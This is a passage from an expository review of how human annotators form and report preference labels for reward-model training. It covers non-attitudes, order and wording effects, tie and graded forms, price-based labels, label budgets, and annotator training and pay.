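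Someone who uses strong words is harder to distinguish from someone who perceives large differences, but how consistently each chooses the same answer can help. Suppose annotators normally choose answer 1 80% of the times they compare a pair. An annotator who merely uses strong words will also choose it 80% of the time, while one who perceives twice the difference, with the same noise, will choose it 94% of the time. The expected gap would reach twice its standard error after about 45 such comparisons from each annotator. Even then, the second annotator could just be more careful, since less noise also makes choices more consistent.

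Direction and strength can also vary together. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* handles this in labels of racist texts by grouping annotators who seem to share a perspective, then estimating each annotator's thresholds within the group. Annotators in the same group can then have different thresholds, and those in different groups may also disagree about which text is worse.

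The closer two annotators' cut-points are, the more labels it takes to tell them apart. Bold and cautious annotators like those in the example would use a strong grade on 68% and 18% of pairs with a difference of 1.39, so half a dozen shared pairs could be enough to distinguish them. If two annotators use strong grades 30% and 40% of the time, it takes about 180 labels from each.

With fewer labels, the best estimate is a compromise between a person's own record and the average. The weight on her own record is

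$$w = \frac{\text{variance between people}}{\text{variance between people} + \text{sampling variance of her record}}$$

Suppose annotators use strong grades 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across annotators. Then $w$ is about 0.35 after 5 labels, 0.68 after 20 and 0.91 after 100. An annotator who gives 12 strong grades in 20 labels has a raw rate of 60%, but the best estimate of her true rate is about 50%.

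*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) tested this kind of compromise on 1,394 people from PRISM who had rated answers from 0 to 100. It gave each person a line, defined by a slope and an offset, to convert a reward model's score into that person's rating. The root-mean-square error on held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line shared by everybody, 23.7 with separate lines, and 23.3 with the compromise. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line. The compromise beat the shared line from 5 ratings per person onwards, but was worse at around 3.

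Most of that gain came from the offsets. Used alone, personal offsets reduced the error by 7.5% and personal slopes by 0.7%. An offset shifts a person's ratings of both answers equally and cancels when she compares them, so personal offsets should help less with preference labels. The correction left the share of pairs ranked correctly at 68.3% because stretching or shifting one person's scale doesn't change the order of the answers. Personal cut-points could change the order only if developers used them during training, when labels from different people affect the same scores.

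Even the slopes aren't purely habits. If a reward model gives high scores for qualities that a person doesn't care about, her ratings will barely follow those scores, and her slope will be shallow even if she uses the whole scale. Raj found that the slopes varied mainly because people valued different things. Demographic data couldn't replace a person's own ratings. Of six characteristics, only gender had a detectable link with the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

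On MultiPref's graded comparisons, the method reduced the error by only 0.5%, although Raj's formula had predicted 18%. He attributes the gap to the assumption that effects are normally distributed, which doesn't suit ordered grades. An ordered logit model with personal cut-points would suit them better, and it could be tested on MultiPref, which has four labels per pair and records who gave each one.

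Such a model would still assume that a person's cut-points do not change. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labels shift with the annotator's state during the work. If an annotator ticks "about the same" more often when she is tired, a fixed personal cut-point averages over her fresh and tired hours. Developers could check for this by placing a few shared pairs throughout each session and comparing the early grades with the late ones.

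## What if the annotator has no settled preference to report?

All the annotator models so far assume that the annotator has a judgement before she ticks anything, even if it is noisy or falls between two grades. Survey researchers and psychologists have found that people also answer questions on which they have no view, and that they sometimes form a view while answering, so a different question would have led them to a different view.

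### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed how a group of Americans had answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's answers two years apart were only weakly related. Answers four years apart were related about as closely, which wouldn't happen if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority had firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

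His model carries over to a two-option preference form. Suppose a fraction $m$ of annotators have a fixed preference about a pair, and the others flip a coin each time they see it. The chance that an annotator makes the same choice twice is

$$m + \frac{1-m}{2}$$

Under Converse's model, the 68% self-agreement from the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would mean that only 36% of annotators had a preference. But it would also fit a group in which every annotator has a preference and follows it 80% of the time. A third look at the pair wouldn't distinguish the two models, since 52% of annotators would choose the same answer all three times under either one. After four looks, 24% of annotators would have split their choices evenly under Converse's model and 15% under the alternative. Telling the models apart would take about a hundred annotators.

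Coin flips, like careless ticks, shrink the score differences that a reward model learns but leave the answers in the right order. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped 10% of the labels in a public preference dataset, which is equivalent to deciding 20% of them by coin flip. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Finer scales reduce the variance of these random labels. A coin flip between 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25, while random ticks spread evenly over five equally spaced grades in the same range have a variance of 0.125. Neither label contains any information about the answers, so the lower variance doesn't show that annotators have finer judgements to report.

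Random ticks do less harm than ticks that follow a shortcut. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that people who find a question difficult or dull often settle for an answer that seems good enough, a habit known as satisficing. They might take the first reasonable option, agree with any statement they are given, or give everything the same rating. An annotator might likewise choose the longer response without reading either closely.

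Such shortcuts don't cancel out. Suppose that 30% of annotators always choose the longer answer and 80% of the others prefer the better one. The reward model learns a reward difference of 1.82 when the longer answer is better and only 0.24 when the shorter one is, although the true difference is 1.39 in both cases.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Some people give steady answers that contradict each other. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 261 male students to choose between pairs of bets and later to price each bet separately. In each pair, one bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize. Students who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. In the first of three experiments, 127 of 173 students did so for every pair in which they had chosen the safer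 bet.

One student, whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed afterwards, had considered these two bets three times each:

| Bet | Terms | Average value | Choices | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150 | 385 | 0 of 3 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 35/36 chance of winning 400 points, otherwise lose 100 | 386 | 3 of 3 | 400, 400, 400 |

Random noise around one fixed value for each bet is a poor explanation, because he chose B every time but always bid more for A. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. Choosing has no such starting point, so the prize matters less. They found the reversals again in Las Vegas, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

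Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them while answering instead of recalling them. An annotator who rates one packing list at a time might rate the longer list higher for its thoroughness, then choose the shorter one when she sees them side by side and notices the ski jacket. More labels of either kind would only increase the reward model's confidence in whichever ranking that format produces. The close match between HelpSteer2's ratings and comparisons is weak evidence against such reversals, because the annotators gave both in one sitting.

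In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller proposed that people hold many considerations, some in conflict, and construct an answer from the ones that come to mind. Suppose 60% of an annotator's considerations favour answer 1, and she goes with the majority of those she thinks of. She picks answer 1 60% of the time if she thinks of one consideration, 65% if three and 73% if nine. This is close to random utility, with the noise coming from memory. But asking her which answer is "more thorough" brings different considerations to mind, which changes the 60% itself.

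People may also be unable to say why they chose one answer over another. Wu asked 50 participants to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected.

The original choices may still have reflected real preferences. The page no longer showed the two answers side by side, so participants may have forgotten which one they chose or trusted the page over their memory. Some gave reasons that fitted their real choice without mentioning the swap. The swap also came after the choice, when the label would already be in a real dataset. The experiment is stronger evidence that a sensible written reason doesn't prove the annotator had a considered preference when choosing.

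### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to preference data by classifying responses. Their examples come from PRISM, and in each one the same person gave different ratings to the same answer.

| Type | What lies behind it | Example and ratings | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50, 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
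| Constructed preference | A view formed from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87, 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47, 1 | Fix the form or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Agreement with a user's view of people who lead insurrections: 63, 85 | Use for training |

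They propose four consistency checks: repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, and comparing a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value. On their account, instability over time suggests a non-attitude, sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, and order effects suggest satisficing. No consistency check can catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "supportive".

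Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They paired similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart. By that standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

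They chose 15 points because it is roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's ratings. But if shifts are normally distributed, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation, however small that standard deviation is, so 36% isn't remarkable in itself.

The PRISM figure is also uncertain. An appendix gives a rate of 55% at the same similarity threshold, from 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The larger set probably matches prompts alone, and PRISM's participants rated several answers to each prompt. In the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers, and 44 of those also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, people may have rated different answers differently.

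Ghafouri and colleagues classified the 44 strict repeats as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 measurement artifacts and 1 genuine preference. They had already excluded repeats with similar ratings, so non-attitudes make up 57% of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings.

The classification also depends on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, largely because of that judgement. A person who rates a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may find it faultless both times but be unsure whether such a trivial reply deserves full marks. Her preference would then be stable while her cut-points shifted, although a rating of 10 is hard to explain that way.

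PluriHarms examined how people rated three pairs of prompts that it judged equivalent despite different wording. The two ratings in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The large gaps are too common to be ordinary noise. If the noise were normally distributed and put 29% of differences above 15 points, it would put only about 3.5% above 30, about a fifth of the actual figure. Wording seems to explain part of the excess, since people rated one version of the reactor request 15 points higher on average. For the other two pairs, the averages differed by about a point or less, so the large swings went both ways and nearly cancelled. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, and nobody rated the same wording twice,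 so there is no baseline for comparison.

### Does removing inconsistent annotators give better data?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points, but their appendix supports smaller effects. The 13 points is the difference between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of annotators. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one moves the overall mean by half as much, about 6.6 points.

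To count the flips, they repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and checked whether most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7.3%). Only the sum of these percentages is close to 18.6%.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within one theme, such as privacy or child harm, by the variance of random selections from the same person's ratings. A high ratio doesn't mean that the person changed her mind. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so ratings within a theme ought to vary.

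One annotator might rate a mild and a severe prompt about privacy 85 and 90 because she considers the whole subject dangerous, while another rates them 20 and 90. The second has a larger spread within the theme and a lower average, yet she might give exactly the same ratings a week later. If lenient people are often lenient because they distinguish mild cases from severe ones, that would help explain, without assuming non-attitudes, why people with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings (a correlation of −0.65).

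A flip therefore shows that the remaining annotators judge differently, but they may not judge better. Opinions about harm also vary with people's backgrounds and experiences. Li and colleagues found that people who had more experience of online abuse or used social media more heavily gave higher ratings, while men and people who were more educated or more liberal gave lower ones. However, these and other traits explained only about 2% of the variation.

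Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic traits barely predict inconsistency, so removing inconsistent annotators probably wouldn't change a panel's demographics much. It would still remove many of the panel's lenient members. Using a random half of the panel would also flip the result on some borderline prompts, but they don't report how many. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

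### The answer that comes last

Order effects are easier to interpret because the order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 conversations from PRISM and showed each participant two answers one after the other, as text or synthetic speech. The 94 participants who passed an attention check each rated up to 20 pairs on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden, then chose an answer or declared a tie. Each answer sometimes came first and sometimes second.

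Participants rated whichever answer came second about 2.6 points higher (95% interval 0.6 to 4.7), with no clear difference between text and speech. When people picked a winner, the average gap in ratings was much larger, at 42 points for text and 28 for speech, but when they declared a tie it was only three or four points. An effect of this size would rarely overturn a clear preference, but on a form without a tie option it could decide the choice in many close pairs. The effect may differ on most text forms, which show both answers at once.

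Broukhim and colleagues also measured reliability, the proportion of variation in ratings that comes from the answers and not from the people rating them. A single rater scored 0.24 for text and 0.31 for speech. If one rater's reliability is $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

$$\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

It takes four raters for text and three for speech to reach a reliability of 0.5, which researchers conventionally call moderate. With nine raters, reliability is about 0.74 for text, just below the usual 0.75 threshold for good reliability, and about 0.80 for speech, just above it.

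These numbers measure agreement between people, and firm but opposing tastes would lower it just as unsettled preferences would. Broukhim and colleagues also found that the text and speech groups favoured the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, although the words were identical. The medium may have changed people's preferences, but the mismatch could also arise because different people rated the two versions, or because averages of nine ratings are noisy when two answers are close.

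### The same person, twice

Self-agreement on identical pairs is more direct evidence, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is one of the few papers to measure it for preferences between model answers. The 68% self-agreement it found looks low given the favourable conditions. Participants judged answers to their own past queries, so they knew what they had wanted. The researchers had also kept only 15 of each person's 100 pairs, choosing those with the largest differences that could be traced to the person's own details. But with only 75 repeats, the true rate could be from about 57% to 79%, and the range would be wider if the ten participants differed a lot from one another.

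People can be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a delay, with the order reversed. The paper reports that each annotator's ratings were highly consistent, but agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So annotators who disagree with one another aren't necessarily guessing. It is unknown whether the same people would also have been consistent if asked which answer they preferred.

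### A weak preference or none?

Defenders of random utility can accept much of this evidence. They can say that an annotator who picks answer 1 in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that a reward model should learn a score difference of 1.10. On Zaller's account, the 75% reflects the balance of her considerations.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading when different considerations come to mind on different days, but they object that it doesn't separate such cases from two others. The annotator may have no preference that the variation could reveal, or her choices may depend on the wording of the question or the order of the answers, effects that a reward model shouldn't learn.

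A random utility model can represent a missing preference as two equal values. A developer can also add a term for the order of the options and estimate it if the order varies. The effect of the question's wording is harder to correct for, because every annotator on a project usually sees the same wording, so its effect can't be estimated from the labels.

Repeated choices on two versions of a form could separate these cases. In the invented figures below, version Y either puts answer 1 second instead of first or words the question differently:

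| Annotator | Picks answer 1 on X | Picks answer 1 on Y | Same choice twice on one version | Same choice on X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference for answer 1 | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| No preference, ticks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| No preference, favours whichever answer comes second | 25% | 75% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Preference that depends on the wording | 55% | 95% | 70.5% | 54.5% |

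Simply repeating a question can't distinguish a weak preference from a habit of choosing the second answer, because both give self-agreement of 62.5%. If the order of the answers is swapped between repeats, the annotator with the habit agrees with herself less than half the time. The annotator who reacts to wording picks answer 1 in 75% of contexts on average, the same as the annotator with a weak preference. But a dataset that uses only version Y would show a 95% preference for answer 1.

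An annotator who picks each answer half the time may have no view, or she may have compared the answers carefully and found them equally good. Researchers could tell which by making one answer clearly worse. If both answers are packing lists, for instance, they could delete the boots and the water bottle from one. An annotator who had been comparing the lists would then choose the intact one nearly every time, while one who had been choosing at random would still pick each about half the time.

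Another test is to give annotators time to list their reasons before choosing. Under Zaller's account, this should make an annotator more consistent because more of her considerations come to mind, whereas someone with no considerations to recall should stay near 50%. The test needs several wordings of the question, since a single wording could also raise consistency by bringing the same reasons to mind each time.

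## How should the preference question be designed?

A team writing a preference form has to decide whether to allow ties, how many grades to offer, how to word them, and whether to show the answers together. It also has to divide its budget between labeling new pairs and relabeling old ones. The best choice often depends on which annotator model is correct.

### Forced choice or tie

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets rarely let annotators express indifference, because a tie seems to carry no useful information. But some pairs call for one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how people and language models curated preference data together, reports that even trained annotators kept finding pairs too ambiguous or subjective to pick a winner confidently.

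For close pairs, a tie option is most useful under randomised rounding and adds little under the ordered logit model. It does harm under the closest-grade rule if annotators' judgements barely vary, because annotators then report a 60–40 preference as a tie.

A tie option gives annotators with no preference an alternative to guessing, but tired annotators can also use it to avoid hard choices. A form could offer "about equally good" and "can't tell" as separate options. The developer could then train on "about equally good" pairs with a target of 0.5, and either leave out "can't tell" pairs or pass them to someone better qualified. A reference book would help an annotator who can't tell which dose of a medicine is right more than a finer scale would. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that people who used language models to help check facts produced better data than people working alone, particularly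 on objective tasks.

### How far a budget goes on one pair

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer 1, and a team wants to estimate that share. A two-option tick has a variance of 0.24. A label on a three-grade form has a variance of 0.04 if annotators use randomised rounding, so one graded label gives as precise an estimate as six ticks. If the graded question takes 30% longer, an hour of graded labelling gives as precise an estimate as about 4.6 hours of ticks (6/1.3).

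Under the closest-grade rule, if everyone knows the share and judges consistently, every three-grade label is 0.5, so the estimate is wrong by 0.1 however many labels the team buys. If people instead tick the answer they prefer on a two-option form, the standard error drops below 0.1 after 24 ticks and keeps falling with more ticks.

The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated share for two budgets. The last row assumes that people report how strongly they feel. It also assumes that half of the majority have a mild preference and tick "about the same", while everyone in the minority has a strong preference.

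| Form and annotators | 13 ticks or 10 graded labels | 130 ticks or 100 graded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, own preference | 0.136 | 0.043 |
| Three grades, randomised rounding | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Three grades, closest grade, wobble of ±0.25 | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Three grades, closest grade, no wobble | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Three grades, own strength of preference | 0.199 | 0.156 |

With the small budget, the closest-grade labels have a smaller error than the two-option ticks, but the team can't tell from them which answer more people prefer. A majority of 13 ticks would identify that answer 77% of the time. In the last row the labels average 0.45, so collecting more would only make the team more confident that answer 2 is the favourite.

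The 30% is an assumption. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people to put a price on each improvement as well as choose an answer. The labellers estimated, without measuring, that this added roughly 6–10% to the time. At 10%, a three-grade label would still be worth about 5.5 ticks per hour. Under randomised rounding, the graded question would have to take six times as long to lose its advantage.

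Under both rules, going from three grades to five makes the labels less noisy or less biased, so five grades look safer than three unless judgements hardly vary. If the developer learns the cut-points, extra grades are most informative on lopsided pairs, so "much better" is more useful to a team comparing a strong model with a weak one than to a team comparing two samples from the same model.

These figures describe precision on one pair, not the accuracy of a reward model. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a tie option removed most of the label noise but raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by only a few percentage points. Annotators also label fewer pairs with a slower form, and less noisy labels won't much improve a reward model trained on too few kinds of prompt.

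### Words, percentages or prices

A developer who learns the cut-points can label the buttons with words, because the method uses only the order of the grades. Soft labels require each grade to mean the same number to annotators as it does in the training code, so a developer who wants them should print the percentage on each button. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, explain that neither is ideal, because worded grades may not be evenly spaced and people may have no ready-made numerical scale. To illustrate the second problem, they ask readers to imagine rating a tweet from 1 to 100 by how conservative or liberal it is.

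Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers need cardinal feedback, meaning labels that record how large an improvement is. They propose measuring improvements in money, a scale that people use every day. They use "ordinal" for labels that record only which answer is better, a narrower meaning than in the rest of the literature on grades.

The argument rests on an impossibility theorem. Suppose two language models differ on only two prompts. Model A gives safer medical advice on one, and model B writes a better packing list on the other. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical advice and the other about the packing list. Their better-or-worse labels are identical, so a training procedure that uses only those labels must choose the same model for both, and one developer gets the model they like less.

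The theorem treats each label as fixed. If choices are instead random, as in the Bradley-Terry model, repeated labels also give some information about how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets rarely repeat a comparison, and that a corrected spelling and a corrected medical error could both win nearly every time. Grades only partly solve this problem, because if both developers tick "much better" on both prompts, their labels are still identical.

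To collect cardinal labels, they asked people to rank two answers and then state the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. In part of the data, people instead expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement. Training then fits the score difference to the price $w$ by minimising

$$(r_1 - r_2 - w)^2$$

People didn't actually pay the prices they stated, so they may have exaggerated them. A general tendency to exaggerate would do little damage, because Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's prices by their standard deviation, but this also removes any real difference in how much people care. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. Ranking the answers first prevents this, at least within a pair, although the size of a price may still depend on how the question is asked.

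Five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, provided over 25,000 judgements. On a small set that several of them labelled, they agreed about 67% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum point out that the prices cluster more tightly around zero than they would in a logistic distribution, and take this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. However, that model makes an assumption about the noise in each choice, while the spread of prices across pairs also depends on which answers the team paired.

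The researchers tested the prices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and with a version of DPO that fits prices instead of choices. In the most direct test, labellers judged three prompts on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. The price version chose the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO in 83.3%. This is decent evidence that prices help when one large improvement competes with two small ones. But the researchers had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the gain.

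In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the exact size of every improvement, so the labels were accurate by construction, as in the simulation by Liu and colleagues. The price version reached a 50% higher average reward.

Training on the human prices gave weaker results:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Price version |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
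| The same, where the difference is mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The price version does better on expensive improvements and worse on style, which fits the theory. But both methods score close to chance on the first measure, and the results depend heavily on the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With a weaker penalty, the price version reached 65.0% on that measure and ordinary DPO reached 50.0%, but with a stronger one both fell to 34.0%. Before a developer could rely on the benefit, someone would need to repeat the experiment with more labellers and a setup in which ordinary training clearly works.

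Prices measure importance and don't estimate what share of people prefer an option. Whitfill and Slocum treat the labels as evidence of one preference, the developer's, and set aside how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. A team that wants to learn what most users prefer would still need to count how many users choose each option.

### Comparing answers or rating each alone

Comparisons cancel out differences in how harshly annotators judge, but ratings can show that both answers are bad, and they require an annotator to read only one answer per label.

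In earlier language research, Sakaguchi and Van Durme compared ratings with rankings. They asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge how common words are, where political statements fall between liberal and conservative, and how good machine translations are. In one method, workers scored each item on its own. Another method inferred scores from pairwise comparisons. In a hybrid of the two, workers saw five items together and scored each separately. The hybrid selected items whose scores were still uncertain and showed them alongside similar ones.

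On several of these tasks, two hybrid scores per item gave about the same quality as the usual three labels, so the same money could cover 50% more items. The main weakness here is that the researchers judged methods by their correlation with a reference answer, which exists for word frequency but may not exist for whether a packing list should include jokes.

In a more recent robotics study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight people watched clips of simulated robots one at a time and sorted them into as many quality classes as they liked. Each person gave 100 ratings on one or both of two tasks. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some classes contained a single clip.

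The training method takes one clip from every class, ranks the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the mean squared difference between predicted rank and human rating. If people rate three clips 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3$. Because only the order of the classes matters, the method can use ratings from people who sort clips into different numbers of classes, such as five and ten, without deciding how far apart the classes are.

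With the human ratings, robots learned faster and scored higher than with an older rating method that uses fixed class boundaries. Participants also reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 on a 1-to-7 scale. But nobody in the study made pairwise comparisons, so this result can't show that rating is easier than comparing.

Kharyal and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise preferences only in simulation, with labels computed from the true reward. Their rating-based method ended with higher scores than all the alternatives on four of six tasks, even though they favoured comparisons by treating one comparison, which requires watching two clips, as the same effort as one rating. The simulation left out severity, fatigue and changing standards, which are the main reasons to expect trouble from ratings.

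For language-model answers, a sensible compromise is to show both answers and ask for a score for each. The differences between scores provide the preference labels, and the scores also show which pairs contain no good answer. HelpSteer2 collected both kinds of judgement in this way. If scoring severity varies a lot, the developer should train on the differences and use the separate scores only to filter out bad pairs.

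### More pairs or more labels per pair

A second label for an old pair costs about as much as a first label for a new pair, because the second annotator also has to read the answers. If the costs are about equal, buying labels for new pairs is usually better for training.

Suppose a reward model has to learn how much a tidier layout raises preference shares. The shares vary from pair to pair with variance $V$, because other features differ, and labels vary around their pair's share with an average variance $S$. If a team spreads $N$ labels over pairs with $m$ labels each, the average label has variance

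$$\frac{mV + S}{N}$$

which is smallest at $m = 1$. If shares average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $V = 0.04$ and, for two-option ticks, $S = 0.20$. The variance is $0.24/N$ with one label per pair and $0.40/N$ with five, so the five-label plan needs two thirds more labels for the same precision. With three grades and randomised rounding, $S$ falls to about 0.04, and the five-label plan needs three times as many. Extra labels for a pair mostly reduce label noise, so they lose value when the form has already reduced it.

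A team still needs repeated labels to measure disagreement, estimate personal cut-points and build a reliable test set, but it can collect them on a small part of the data. Whitfill and Slocum, for example, gave each training pair to one labeller and measured agreement on a separate set.

### Changing the annotator to fit the model

A team can also keep its annotator model and try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the grid-based delivery game from the earlier work on regret. They wanted some participants to compare clips by the reward earned and others by regret. Participants first learned how many points everything in the game was worth.

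| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show each clip's total or regret on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Slightly | No clear effect |

Showing the totals requires knowing the true reward, which is what a real project is meant to discover, so the other rows matter more in practice. In the last row, "Which path do you prefer?" became "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for summed reward and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then a new game exhausted people. Untrained participants were also already fairly close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

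The statistical tests compare individual labels, and labels from one person tend to be similar. With nine or ten people per group, the results may therefore look more certain than they are. Teaching people to sum rewards made their choices more predictable, but the rewards learned from those choices led to worse behaviour than rewards learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the summed-reward model, under which very different rewards can explain the same choices.

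None of these experiments used answers from language models, where summed reward and regret usually make the same predictions. For such answers, a comparable intervention would teach annotators what each grade means. They could practise on pairs where the share of people who preferred answer 1 is known, and see that share after each tick. This feedback might also make annotators more likely to tick the closest grade every time, since players in guessing games maximise more when they learn their results. That would be a reason to combine the training with five grades instead of three.

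### Monitoring and paying for attention

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses careless answers. In its model, an annotator gives a pair full attention with probability $\eta$, so the lapse rate is $1 - \eta$. A company wants to know, for instance, whether an annotator attends to every pair or only to 80% of them.

The usual method is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. If $p$ is the chance that an attentive annotator picks answer 1 and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does, they agree with probability

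$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When an attentive annotator and an expert each have a 0.6 chance of choosing response A, they agree 52% of the time. An annotator who attends to only 80% of pairs agrees with the expert 51.6% of the time, so close pairs are almost useless for detecting inattention. On three of the four real datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator. If a company can afford that many expert checks every week, it might as well hire the experts to annotate.

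They propose showing annotators some pairs twice. Let $\delta$ be the chance that an attentive annotator guesses on the second look anyway. She then agrees with herself with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, this is 95% for an annotator who attends to every pair and 86% for one who attends to 80% of pairs. About 110 repeated pairs would be enough to distinguish these two annotators with a 5% error rate in each direction, and no expert would have to look at the pairs.

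The method depends on $\delta$ being small and known, because we can estimate only the product $\eta(1-\delta)$ from self-agreement. For example, attentive people with weak preferences could have produced the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, but a company that assumed $\delta = 0.1$ would conclude that those people had ignored most of the pairs.

The paper then compares two ways to pay annotators when the company can observe only these noisy checks. One is a bonus for passing a threshold, such as 90 matches out of 100, and the other is pay that rises steadily with the number of matches. The bonus gives someone comfortably above the threshold little reason to try harder. In theory, the company's loss from not observing attention directly shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the bonus and $1/n$ under steadily rising pay, where $n$ is the number of checks.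 Increasing $n$ from 100 to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its former size under the bonus and to 25% under steadily rising pay.

These theorems assume that the annotator chooses only how much attention to give. A real annotator could also earn the full amount by always choosing the longer answer, because her choices would be perfectly consistent. The theory covers two-option labels. On a graded form, she could also stay consistent by always ticking "about the same".

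Paying people to agree with each other has a different problem, which is that it can make a modest majority look unanimous. If 60% of people prefer answer 1, a person who prefers answer 2 can raise her chance of agreeing with a colleague from 40% to 60% by choosing answer 1. If everyone reasons this way, everyone chooses answer 1. Whitfill and Slocum paid bonuses for agreement, so their labellers had some reason to guess what the others would say.

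### Do trained annotators just supply convenient labels?

Training annotators and paying them bonuses both encourage them to give the labels a model predicts. One objection is that this improves the model's fit without making the labels more informative, because annotators may learn to give convenient labels instead of honest ones. Annotators do adapt their answers to what they think the labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed they were training a system.

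Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. This is a good defence of teaching people what a grade means. An annotator who learns to reserve "much better" for near-unanimous preferences can keep her opinions about packing lists, and her labels become easier to interpret.

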